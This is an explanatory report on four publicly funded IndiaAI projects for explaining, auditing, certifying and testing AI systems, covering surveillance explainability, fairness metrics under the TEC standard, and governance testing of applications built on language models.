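# India's publicly funded projects for explaining, auditing, certifying and testing AI systems

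## The four projects and what each is meant to check

The IndiaAI Mission is India's national programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, and IndiaAI, a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs it. Most of its money goes to computing power, home-grown models and start-ups. One of the Mission's seven pillars, Safe and Trusted AI, pays for tools, frameworks and guidelines for responsible AI. In October 2024 IndiaAI chose eight projects to fund under this pillar. Four of them build ways to scrutinise AI systems: a surveillance model that can explain its output, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with citizens, a tool for certifying fairness, and a framework for testing applications built on language models.

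Safe and Trusted AI is by far the smallest pillar of the Mission, which has a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). The government put the pillar's share at Rs 20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the total, in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house (2024). Computing capacity gets Rs 4,563 crore, and even overheads and contingency get five times as much as safety.

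### How IndiaAI chose them

The selection began before the Mission existed. MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI* opened on 22 December 2023 and closed on 4 February 2024, under an older scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence. The call's themes match those of the projects IndiaAI later announced, so it is almost certainly the first-round call. It offered grants for ten projects on ten themes. Applicants had to show a new idea, a realistic budget, measurable milestones and a plan they could finish within two years. Evaluators also looked for partnerships between universities, industry and civil society.

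The IndiaAI Mission selected eight projects from more than 2,000 proposals, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024). Two of the ten themes, algorithm fairness tools and ethical AI frameworks, have no selected project, although the one selected under "certification" is essentially a fairness tool. The four selected projects outside the scope of this report deal with making models forget training data, generating synthetic data to reduce bias, reducing bias in medical AI, and protecting privacy in machine learning.

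IndiaAI opened a second round on 10 December 2024. It drew over 400 proposals and produced five more projects, which the government announced in Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Three of the five detect deepfakes, one measures gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one tests generative AI systems for security weaknesses. These bring the total to 13. *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), from the news agency IANS, wrongly says the government approved 13 projects "for deepfake detection". Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), which summarises an official release of 27 July 2026, correctly describes the 13 as ranging from bias mitigation to explainability.

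The titles and aims in the table come from the official list of the first eight projects, which the Press Information Bureau published. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described all eight as "underway" in a single line, which is the most recent official update on them as a group.

| Theme | Institutions | Official title | Stated aim | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
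| Explainable AI framework | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology (DIAT), Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Enabling Explainable and Privacy Preserving AI for Security | Models that analyse human activity in crowded places and give accurate, interpretable results | Underway in March 2026; still among the named projects in July 2026 |
| AI algorithm auditing tool | CivicDataLab | ParakhAI - An open-source framework and toolkit for Participatory Algorithmic Auditing | To involve citizens in designing, developing and deploying systems that make decisions by algorithm | Underway in March 2026; a project page and some code are public |
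| AI ethical certification framework | IIIT Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Tools for assessing fairness of AI model | A three-step certification process: bias risk assessment, work on metrics, bias testing | Underway in March 2026; a technical paper on the tool, Nishpaksh, is public |
| AI governance testing framework | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; TEC | Track-LLM, Transparency, Risk Assessment, Context & Knowledge for Large Language Models | To find and fill gaps in existing governance tests for the uses and deployment of language models | "Under Development" on the university's project page |

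### Why a telecom body is a partner

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) appears twice in the table and is also a partner in the privacy project, so it is involved in three of the first eight projects. TEC is the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications and usually writes standards for telecom equipment, networks and services. India Education Diary's *Telecommunication Engineering Centre and Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Forge MoU* describes it as the recognised standard-setter for telecoms and related information technology. In 2023 it also published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems.

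A standard of that kind needs software to take the measurements and researchers to work out which measurements make sense, and TEC went to universities for both. On 3 November 2023, seven weeks before MeitY's call opened, it signed a memorandum of understanding with IIIT Delhi, an engineering university. They agreed to develop tools for systematically assessing the risk of bias, and a framework for evaluating and certifying the fairness and reliability of AI. These plans closely resemble the project that IndiaAI later funded. The university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence led the work under the memorandum.

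The agreement with Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, followed on 14 February 2024, ten days after the call's published deadline. It also covered bias and fairness and was meant to build on the TEC standard. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *Amrita and Telecommunication Engineering Centre Join Hands* (2024) presents the Track-LLM project as the continuation of the agreement, but the project deals with language models and services built on them, where fairness is one concern among several.

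TEC's involvement in the fairness project is useful because TEC wrote the standard and can settle what it means when the programmers are unsure. But if TEC helps to build the measuring tool, a good result from the tool is weak evidence that the standard itself measures the right thing. Debarka Sengupta, who headed the IIIT Delhi centre, described academia as TEC's "impartial partner". How impartial the university's researchers can be depends largely on whether they feel free to criticise the standard as well as implement it.

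### Four kinds of scrutiny, and one loan model

MeitY's call describes explanation, auditing, certification and governance testing separately, but the descriptions run into one another. Fairness, transparency and accountability turn up as goals of both auditing and certification, for instance. The definitions here are narrower:

- An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. A model's explainability is the degree to which somebody can give people such an account accurately and usefully.
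- An algorithmic audit is an examination of an AI system, and often of its use and effects, against stated criteria. In a participatory audit the people whom the system affects help to decide what the auditors examine, supply evidence or judge the result.
- Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system met a published standard.
- Governance testing checks whether an AI application, in its setting, meets requirements such as transparency, traceability and managed risk.

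A hypothetical case shows how much the four projects differ. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants from 0 to 100 and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. The model uses income, debts, repayment history and home postcode. A woman scores 52, so the bank refuses her a loan.

The applicant wants to know why she was refused, and the loan officer who has to face her may want to know too. An explanation might be that her debts took 5 points off her score and her postcode took off 10. Giving that explanation requires her file, access to the model, and a way to check that the explanation is true of the model and not just plausible. One simple check is to change only the postcode and run the model again. If the score rises to about 62, the explanation is correct. If it hardly moves, the explanation is wrong. But a correct explanation doesn't make the decision fair. In this case it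 would mean the bank refused her because of where she lives, and in a city where neighbourhoods divide along lines of caste or religion, that may be the discrimination she suspected. One applicant's explanation also can't show whether the same thing happens to thousands of others.

That is a question for an audit, and the person asking might be a regulator, a journalist, a borrowers' association or the bank's own risk team. The auditor needs records of many applications. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the bank approved 600 of the men and 450 of the women. The gap of 15 percentage points is a fairness metric, a number that compares a model's outputs or errors between groups. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups the auditor compares. The gap alone does not answer the question, because the men and women who applied may differ in their ability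 to repay. That difference is hard to check, because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to and has no repayment records on this loan for the 550 women it turned away.

Some of the harm may also be missing from the files, for example if branch staff told women not to bother applying. A participatory audit is more likely to find this, since borrowers can report it. Still, an audit covers only a certain period and the criteria the auditors chose, and the woman with the score of 52 may learn nothing about her own case from even a careful audit of the whole loan book. The bank can also choose not to act on the findings.

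Now suppose the bank is buying the model from a software company and wants assurance that it treats groups acceptably, without having to investigate this itself. Certification is for people in this position, who must rely on somebody else's test. It requires more than an audit does: a published standard with a procedure and a pass mark, test data, recorded results, and a body with the authority to certify the outcome. The buyer gets a short answer about one version of the model, covering only the attributes that were tested. A model that passed on sex may still treat castes differently. The result may also no longer hold if the company retrains the model a month later, or if the bank starts using the loan score to screen job applicants, a use for which nobody tested it.

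Governance testing covers the service around the model. The bank's compliance officer, or an outside supervisor, asks whether the applicant knew that a model had scored her, whether a person with the power to overturn the refusal reviews appeals, and who has to act if errors start to rise. A good way to test this is to pick ten refusals at random and try to trace each one from the letter back to the data and model version behind it, since written policies are poor evidence. In its call, MeitY gives AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, as its example of such testing.

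Track-LLM addresses the problems that would arise if the bank added a chatbot, built on a general-purpose language model, to answer customers' questions about their loans. The chatbot would be a downstream application, with its own users, data and risks, whatever tests the underlying language model had passed. Even if the bank's scoring model were certified and perfectly explainable, the chatbot might tell the woman that she was refused because her income was too low, when the real reasons were her debts and postcode. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham describes the concern as whether people can responsibly trust a system with a given task in a given environment, which is a broader question than whether the model can do the task. Governance testing can miss problems too, because a bank can log every refusal, disclose its use of AI and hear every appeal on time while using a model that is bad at predicting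 who will repay.

### Money, deadlines and legal force

The official announcements of the four projects give no funding amounts, delivery dates, required deliverables or progress reports for the individual projects. If the ministry has given Parliament more detail, a likely place for it is the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, presented on 30 March 2026.

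If all 13 projects draw on the pillar's Rs 20.46 crore, an even split gives each less than Rs 1.6 crore, and less still if the pillar pays for anything else. The funding probably also started late. The entire Mission spent only Rs 19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), and IndiaAI picked the first eight projects that year. The call capped projects at two years. Counted from the announcement, that period ended in October 2026, but a team whose grant arrived in the spring of 2025 would have until the spring of 2027, so a project still "underway" is not necessarily overdue.

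In mid-2025 Kavita Bhatia, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that the government would release four responsible AI tools between September and December of that year. Elets eGov's *India to Roll Out Four Responsible AI Solutions on AIKosh This September* (2025) reported that they would be open source and would appear on AIKosh, the government's AI platform. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Gets Real* shows that they were four of the first eight projects. At most some of them are among the four in the table, since the reports listed their areas as machine learning (perhaps a slip for machine unlearning), bias mitigation, risk and fairness. Fairness most likely means the IIIT Delhi tool, and risk could mean Track-LLM. Three months after the planned release period ended, New India Samachar still described all eight projects as underway. Some tools may have had an early release by then, but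 that description gives little reason to think they were finished.

No Indian rule appears to require anyone to use the tools, and government policy leans against creating one. In Rajya Sabha's *Voluntary Guidelines and Ethical Standards for Organisations Involved in AI* (2024), the answer that lists the eight projects, the government said it wanted to encourage organisations to follow good practices voluntarily. The national AI governance guidelines, which MeitY unveiled in November 2025, also favour voluntary measures. As summarised in Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), they advise developers to explore algorithmic auditing and automated bias detection, and advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these prove necessary. The summary also states that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". In Outlook Business' *Govt, academia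 developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing*, the head of IndiaAI describes the tools as something anyone building an AI application can use to test it.

Voluntary use suits explaining, certifying and testing AI systems better than auditing them, because a company can do the first three with its own product whenever it sees a benefit. An outside auditor needs records that only the operator holds. With no legal right to them, the borrowers' association in the example would depend on the bank's willingness to share them or on what its members could gather themselves.

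Telecoms may be the first sector where expectations for AI become binding. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the sector's regulator, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom systems on 30 October 2026. The draft is not binding, but TEC already writes the industry's standards.

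## Explaining the output of a surveillance model

The Press Information Bureau published a one-sentence aim for the project by DIAT and Mindgraph, and the government has said nothing else about the project's content. The project is titled "Enabling Explainable and Privacy Preserving AI for Security", but the aim mentions only accurate and interpretable results, not privacy.

The project's stated aim is a surveillance system that explains its own output. This is narrower than the theme IndiaAI put it under, "Explainable AI Framework", which suggests something that other developers could apply to their own models. A hospital or a bank would have little use for a model trained on crowds, but it might want the software that generates the explanations, if it works with other models, and any procedure for testing whether the explanations are correct. A railway operator might want the method of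 hiding identities in video. The official description doesn't list any of these as a separate product.

Neither DIAT nor Mindgraph appears to have published a paper, a project page or a demonstration. India Science and Technology's *Intelligent video based human activity analysis* lists an earlier DIAT project on the subject in 2020–21, led by S. V. Dhavale, with a budget of about Rs 39 lakh (a lakh is 100,000) from the Defence Research and Development Organisation. That separate project is weak evidence of who leads the present one or how it works. The partners could choose among several established methods, and which they chose is unknown.

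### From video to alert

Suppose a camera in a railway station films a man running through a crowd, and the system flags him as a threat. A typical classifier takes a short clip, say 16 frames, and passes each frame through a convolutional neural network. The network turns each frame into small grids of numbers called feature maps, each with high values where a certain visual pattern occurs. A second network, often an LSTM, which carries information from frame to frame, then combines the results in order, because one still image may not be enough to tell running from walking. The output is a score for each activity in the training data, for example 0.92 for running and 0.05 for walking.

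Even if a surveillance model correctly labels a man in a station as running, he may not be a threat; he may be late for a train. The alert could come from a written rule against running in that part of the station, or from an anomaly detector, a model that learns to separate normal footage from abnormal footage. If a rule triggers the alert, only the label "running" needs explaining. An explanation of an anomaly detector's output may correctly point to the man's speed without explaining why speed should count as dangerous.

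A common way to explain such a label is a heat map over the image, and a common way to make one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). For one frame it works like this:

1. Run the model and take its raw score for "running", $y$, before it converts the scores to probabilities.
2. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and take its feature maps $A^k$.
3. Calculate how much $y$ would change if each value in each map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
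4. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

6. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the frame and lay it over the picture as colour.

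Suppose the layer has only three maps, which respond to bent legs, bags and walls, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. At the man's knees the maps have values of 2, 0 and 1, so the heat is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. At his backpack the values are 0, 3 and 1, so the heat is 0.7. On a bare wall the values are 0, 0 and 2. The weighted sum is −0.4, so the wall stays dark. Real layers have hundreds of maps, and few of them respond to a feature that people have a name for.

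The heat map is coarse. A common design reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which could contain several people in a distant view of a crowd. The map also doesn't show why a region affected the output. Heat on the backpack could come from its shape, its colour or the fact that people with backpacks often run in the training videos.

Some models discard the picture and work from a skeleton, the estimated positions of a person's joints in each frame. An explanation then ranks the joints by their influence on the model's score, perhaps with knees and ankles at the top. A tester can check the ranking by shifting one joint at a time and recording the change in the score. This is hard in crowds, because people block the camera's view of each other's limbs.

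Explanations can also use named concepts. DANCE, the system in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025), bases its predictions on motion, object and scene concepts. An operator might then learn that the alert about the running man rests mostly on "railway platform", which would be a good reason to ignore it. Engineers can also edit the model through its concepts without retraining it. *TraCE* (2026) derives its motion concepts from the paths things follow through the video, so it can describe objects and several people interacting as well as a single body, which makes it better suited to crowds.

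### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review covering models that combine different types of data, defines an explanation as faithful if the features it presents as important really are important to the model. A heat map that highlights a running man's legs would be unfaithful if the model had reacted mainly to his backpack, but an operator would probably still accept it, because legs are where a person would look. The review lists 18 papers that measured faithfulness and about twice as many that judged explanations qualitatively, for example by whether they seemed intuitive.

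*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the more practical criterion that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the alert depends on the man's legs and not his backpack, it should disappear when he slows to a walk and remain when he takes the backpack off.

Researchers usually test an explanation of a video model's output by removing the evidence it highlights and checking whether the model's confidence falls. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) applies this test to a method that picks out the frames whose motion matters. On EGTEA, a collection of cooking videos, the method scored 0.82 for the effect of removing its chosen frames, against 0.11 and 0.12 for two comparison methods. The opposite test keeps only the highlighted frames. On another dataset, Something-Something V2, the method scored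 0.62 for removal but only 0.13 for retention. The chosen frames in that dataset, about 22% of the total, mattered to the prediction but could not support it alone.

In the same work, the method kept on average only 0.8 of 8 frames as evidence of motion for the activity "wash", while the classifier remained about 90% confident. The classifier was presumably recognising a sink rather than the act of washing. A crowd monitor that similarly recognised "running" without relying on motion might flag a man standing still on a platform with a backpack. An operator would not discover this from heat maps of men who really were running.

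In a removal test, some of the fall in confidence may come from the strangeness of the input, because a clip with missing frames is unlike anything in the training data. Another test replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. A method that only outlines whatever moves would fail this test. In *When, Where, and Why* (2026), which explains a model's judgements about faces in video, agreement with the original explanations fell from 1.0 to between −0.12 and −0.22 after randomisation. This rules out explanations that ignore what the model learned, but an explanation can depend on the trained model and still leave out the main reason for its judgement.

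In *A systematic benchmarking of XAI methods for weapon recognition for video surveillance*, AlSuwaidi, Kurugollu and colleagues (2026) compared explanation methods on a classifier of weapon-related activity. They argue that accuracy alone is not enough for auditing or for operators' decisions. A similar comparison on Indian crowd footage from the DIAT project would be useful even if nobody deployed the model.

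### Hiding people and explaining alerts

The project's title mentions both explanation and privacy, and these conflict. Allana's *Conceptualisation and Implementation of Human-centric Privacy Preserving Framework for Explainable AI* describes attacks that use explanations to extract training data or sensitive details of the input. Defences against these attacks can reduce both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

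In the station, the most informative explanation is the original video with a heat map on top, but this also shows the operator a clear picture of the man and everybody near him. If the system stores its explanations for later review, it creates a file of people it has flagged, most of them probably harmless. If it blurs the people before adding the heat map, the operator can't tell whether the man is holding a knife or an umbrella.

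A model can recognise what people are doing in a video even when the people themselves have been encrypted. In *Unlocking trust*, Yousuf, Lee and colleagues (2024) used one network to find the outlines of people in video, then encrypted those regions into visual noise. A classifier trained on the protected video identified activities with 94% accuracy, and they also examined it with Grad-CAM. The classifier therefore didn't need to see faces or clothes, but it may have been using people's outlines or the background. The background would be of little help in a station, where everyone shares the same one. The paper is partly advocacy for this kind of surveillance, since its full title ends "Say no to bans!"

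*Unmasking Performance Gaps* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2025), a study of anomaly detection, gives more reason for caution. It used UCF-Crime, a dataset of surveillance videos with 13 kinds of abnormal event, such as robbery and assault. Abdulaziz and Bondarev made four versions of the dataset, with the people blurred, blacked out, encrypted or covered with computer-drawn avatars, then trained and tested four detectors on each version. The table shows the results for the two detectors that differed most. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal moment above a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

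| Protection | PEL4VAD, AUC | PEL4VAD, false alarms | BN-WVAD, AUC | BN-WVAD, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.16% | 0.35% | 83.55% | 47.98% |
| Blurring | 84.72% | 0.63% | 81.72% | 44.74% |
| Blacking out | 84.53% | 0.22% | 84.52% | 99.65% |
| Encryption | 82.52% | 0.45% | 81.22% | 100% |
| Avatars | 84.21% | 0.32% | 82.72% | 35.18% |

PEL4VAD lost less than three points of AUC under any protection and raised few false alarms. BN-WVAD's AUC rose when people were blacked out, but its false alarm rate went to almost 100%. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm depends on whether a score passes a threshold. Blacking people out seems to have pushed the scores of nearly all the normal footage past that threshold. Abdulaziz and Bondarev suspect that BN-WVAD reacted to the protection itself, including places where the software had missed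 a person or cut one out badly. Such mistakes are likely to be more common in dense crowds, and each missed person is also a privacy failure. A project that reported only AUC or accuracy on protected video could therefore hide the fact that its system was unusable.

*Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) removes private attributes from the model's internal features instead of altering the picture, with little loss in recognising actions or detecting anomalies. However, an operator still has to see the video to check an alert. Skeletons are perhaps the most promising compromise for DIAT's purpose. A model that receives only joint positions can't react to a skullcap or skin colour, so the choice of input rules out some explanations for an alert before anyone draws a heat map. Skeletons don't provide full anonymity, because a person's gait can identify them, and the model would miss a weapon. Whichever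 method a team uses, it can measure the conflict directly by running the same removal tests on the original and protected footage.

### Whether an explained alert justifies the camera

Large stations and festivals have more cameras than people to watch them. *Sentinels in the System* (2025), by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, describes Indian cities using AI to analyse crowds and detect anomalies. NITI Aayog's favourable profile of the company Graymatics, *Indian Tech Company Uses Predictive AI to Transform CCTV Surveillance*, lists fights, fires, traffic accidents and overcrowding among the events the company's software can detect. Early warning of overcrowding could save lives, and it requires counting people without judging any individual.

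Flagging individuals is harder to defend, partly because most alerts would be false. If 100,000 people pass through a station each day and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 100 false alerts a day. If a real attacker comes once in 100 days, there are 10,000 false alerts for each real attacker. Good explanations would help, since an operator could dismiss an alert explained as "running, nothing in hands" in seconds. Persuasive but unfaithful explanations would make things worse by giving guards a reason to stop people who were wrongly flagged.

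Even if every explanation were faithful, the civil-liberties objection to surveillance would remain. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, argues that indiscriminate surveillance of public places violates the constitutional right to privacy and discourages protest. Its example closest to the DIAT project is in Lucknow, where over a thousand cameras alert police to signs of distress such as "a wave for help or unusual gestures". The stated purpose is to protect women and other vulnerable people. The report warns of false alerts and of police using the network against Muslims and interfaith couples.

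The purpose of a surveillance system can also change after it is installed. Delhi Police acquired facial recognition to look for missing children, and CSOH and IFF report that it was later used at the 2019 protests against the citizenship law. A faithful explanation of the model's output would not reveal such a change. "He was running" is as accurate an explanation for an alert at a demonstration that police have just charged as for one at a railway station. It explains the model's output but does not address the objection, which is about who may watch the crowd, for what purpose and under what law.

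Explanations could still help to restrain surveillance if someone outside the police could examine them. A log showing that alerts were regularly based on religious dress would be strong evidence of discrimination. The man in the station is unlikely to produce that evidence himself, since he may never learn that a system flagged him. CSOH and IFF want independent oversight of all AI that law enforcement buys or uses, and a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, finds that no authority currently exists to curb the state's power to deploy such technologies.

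## Certifying fairness under the telecom standard

Nishpaksh, the tool that IIIT Delhi and TEC are building for the IndiaAI Mission, measures whether a model treats groups of people differently and produces a report that a certifier could use. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) describe the tool in *Nishpaksh* and test it on three models, making it the only one of the four projects with published test results. By the usual measure, however, the model they call fair is less fair than one of the two they call biased.

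### The standard's three steps

TEC issued a draft of its fairness standard in late December 2022, according to nasscom (2023), India's technology industry association. The final version, TEC 57050:2023, followed on 7 July 2023. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes three steps. Agarwal and Kumar work at TEC.

1. Assess the risk of bias. A questionnaire about the data, the model and its setting places the system at high, medium or low risk.
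2. Choose metrics and thresholds. The assessor picks fairness metrics that suit the use and decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable.
3. Test for bias. The assessor runs the system, including in specific scenarios, and compares the results across groups defined by sex, race, age and so on.

The risk level helps to determine how much test data the assessor needs and how strict the thresholds should be.

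Nishpaksh turns these steps into a web dashboard. Its questionnaire covers seven domains:

- Data: whether the records carry over past discrimination, represent every group and have consistent labels.
- Model: how the developers designed and trained it, and whether it performs equally well for each group.
- Pipeline and infrastructure: whether data leaks between training and testing, and whether engineers put efficiency ahead of fairness.
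- Interface and integration: whether some groups find the system harder to use.
- Deployment: whether real-world data differ from the training data or drift over time.
- Human in the loop: whether human reviewers reduce bias or add to it.
- Whole system: error rates by group, and bias at each point in a user's path through the service.

The tool rates each domain from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). Prakash and colleagues don't explain how these ratings translate into the standard's three levels. Their criteria mostly describe how carefully the developers worked, so a system gets the lowest rating if its developers used validated practices to reduce bias at every stage. The draft standard's high-risk category instead included systems that significantly affect people's eligibility for benefits. A carefully built loan model could therefore be low-risk under the tool but high-risk under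 the draft standard. If developers fill in the questionnaire themselves, they also have an incentive to give flattering answers, which could lead to an easier test.

In the second step, the user enters the type of model, the task and the sector, because a hospital and a recruiter may need different metrics. In the third, the tool uses a dataset with true outcomes and sensitive attributes to calculate the model's accuracy and fairness metrics.

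It also calculates 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test records, allowing repeats, and recalculates each metric for every sample. Suppose the bank from the earlier example tests its loan model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and finds a gap of 15 percentage points in approvals. The interval would run from about 11 to 19 points. With only 100 of each, it would run from about 1 to 29, which is too wide to show whether the model meets a 10-point threshold.

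The final report has a summary with the risk category, a table of scores, and a detailed section with all the answers and charts. It follows TEC's certification template.

### From approval rates to one score

Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the shares of the privileged and unprivileged groups for which the model predicts the favourable outcome. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share the model predicts correctly among people whose actual outcome is favourable. Here, it is the share of applicants who get a loan among those who would repay it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share who get a loan among those who would not repay it.

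Suppose 700 of the 1,000 men and 700 of the 1,000 women would repay. The bank approves 560 of those men and 420 of those women, plus 40 men and 30 women who would default. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, as before.

| Metric | Formula in the Nishpaksh paper | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (SPD) | $r_1 - r_0$ | 0.15 |
| Normalised disparate impact (NDI) | $r_1/r_0 - 1$ | 0.33 |
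| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | $TPR_1 - TPR_0$ | 0.20 |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | $\frac{1}{2}[(FPR_1 - FPR_0) + (TPR_1 - TPR_0)]$ | 0.12 |
| Equalized odds (EO) | $\lvert FPR_1 - FPR_0\rvert + \lvert TPR_1 - TPR_0\rvert$ | 0.23 |

Zero means parity on all five. The Bias Index combines the metrics for one sensitive attribute, and the Fairness Score combines the indexes for all of them:

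$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(M_{ij}-M'_j)^2} \qquad FS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}BI_i^2}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the value of metric $j$ for attribute $i$, $M'_j$ is the value to compare it with, $n$ is the number of metrics, and $m$ is the number of attributes.

The Bias Index and Fairness Score both come from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), where $M'_j$ is the ideal value, 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. By this measure, the loan model has a Bias Index of 0.22 for sex and, if sex is the only attribute, a Fairness Score of 0.78. The paper suggests treating a system as fair if its Bias Index is at most 0.1 and its Fairness Score is at least 0.9, so the loan model would fail.

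Prakash and colleagues cite the same paper for the formula but define $M'_j$ as the value for a "baseline fair model", so the index measures how far a model is from another model rather than from treating groups equally. TEC staff, in the 2025 account of the standard, describe the index as a comparison with ideal values.

### The test on COMPAS

COMPAS is a score that American states such as California and Florida have used to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. The COMPAS dataset records offenders' age, sex, race and previous offences, and whether they reoffended within two years. Researchers have long used it to study bias, so it is a reasonable first test. But it has no data on caste or Indian regions, and the main argument for an Indian tool is that foreign toolkits neglect such attributes.

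Prakash and colleagues trained three logistic regression models, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. They trained the baseline under a constraint meant to enforce equal rates of favourable predictions. The other two had no such constraint. The race model used race-sensitive features, and the gender model used gender-related ones. The first five columns of figures below are their results. The last two columns are indexes calculated from those five metrics, because the researchers report neither index nor score for these models.

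| Model | SPD | NDI | EOD | AOD | EO | Bias Index, measured from the baseline | Bias Index, measured from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ("fair") | 0.187 | 0.753 | 0.226 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Race | 0.106 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gender | −0.287 | −0.699 | −0.368 | −0.273 | 0.273 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

For the race model, the differences from the baseline are −0.081, −0.385, −0.132, −0.102 and −0.102. Their squares add up to 0.193. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives 0.20. The same steps give 0.76 for the gender model, and combining the two results gives a Fairness Score of about 0.44.

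Measured from zero, the baseline's index is 0.38, about twice the race model's 0.18. The race model is closer to parity on all five metrics, yet Prakash and colleagues write that the baseline is closest. Its SPD of 0.187 also suggests that the constraint failed, since it should have brought that figure close to zero. Somebody may have swapped the figures for the baseline and the race model, which would fit the paper's text much better, but this is a guess.

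Measuring from a baseline would be a serious flaw in a certification tool even if the figures were in the right places. The baseline gets a perfect index of 0 however unfair it is, and the race model gets a penalty for differing from it, even though the difference is an improvement. A company that could choose its own baseline could make almost any model look fair. The software may use the correct formula, in which case the mistake is only in the paper.

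The equalized-odds figures for all the models are also half what the paper's own formula gives. The baseline's true positive rates differ by 0.226, and its average odds difference of 0.176 implies that its false positive rates differ by 0.126. The formula adds these gaps, which gives 0.352, but the printed figure is 0.176. This error matters less than the choice of baseline, because correcting it barely changes the Fairness Score.

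It is also unclear which prediction counts as favourable. The formulas treat 1 as the favourable outcome, but in the data 1 means that the person reoffended. Dividing SPD by NDI recovers the underlying rates. If the printed formulas are taken literally, the race model predicts reoffending for 39% of white defendants and 29% of everyone else, and the gender model predicts it for 12% of men and 41% of women. Both results look reversed, because men reoffend more often than women and the usual complaint about COMPAS is bias against black defendants. The software may have subtracted the groups in the opposite order from the printed formulas.

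This could change whether the race model passes a fairness test. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, there is adverse impact if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is below 80% of the other's. If the outcome with rates of 39% and 29% is favourable, the ratio is 73% and the model fails. If it is unfavourable, the favourable rates are 61% and 71%, the ratio is 85% and the model passes. No corrected version of the paper has been found.

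### How the choice of metric decides the verdict

Fairness metrics can conflict even when they are calculated correctly. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 men and 450 of the 1,000 women would repay, and the bank's model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors, so EOD, AOD and EO are all zero, but SPD is still 0.15 and NDI is 0.33. An assessor who used only the three error-based metrics would report a Bias Index of 0, while one who used all five would report 0.16 and fail the model.

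The bank could achieve statistical parity by approving another 150 women, all of whom would default. The false positive rate would then be 27% for women and zero for men. Unless groups repay at the same rate, even a perfect model can't satisfy both kinds of metric. Choosing between them is a moral and legal question. If women repay less often because employers underpay them, someone might reasonably think that a bank should not pass the disadvantage on. The standard sensibly leaves the choice to the assessor, but two honest assessors can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

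The 2022 paper's experiments show how sensitive the index is to a single metric. On an insurance dataset, four of the five metrics were close to zero, but disparate impact was 0.75 against an ideal of 1. This raised the index to 0.11, just over the limit. Without that metric, the index would have been about 0.02. In the COMPAS test, NDI accounts for about three-quarters of the squared total for each of the two biased models. Prakash and colleagues describe NDI as running from −1 to 1, but a ratio minus one has no upper limit, so NDI can easily outweigh the other metrics.

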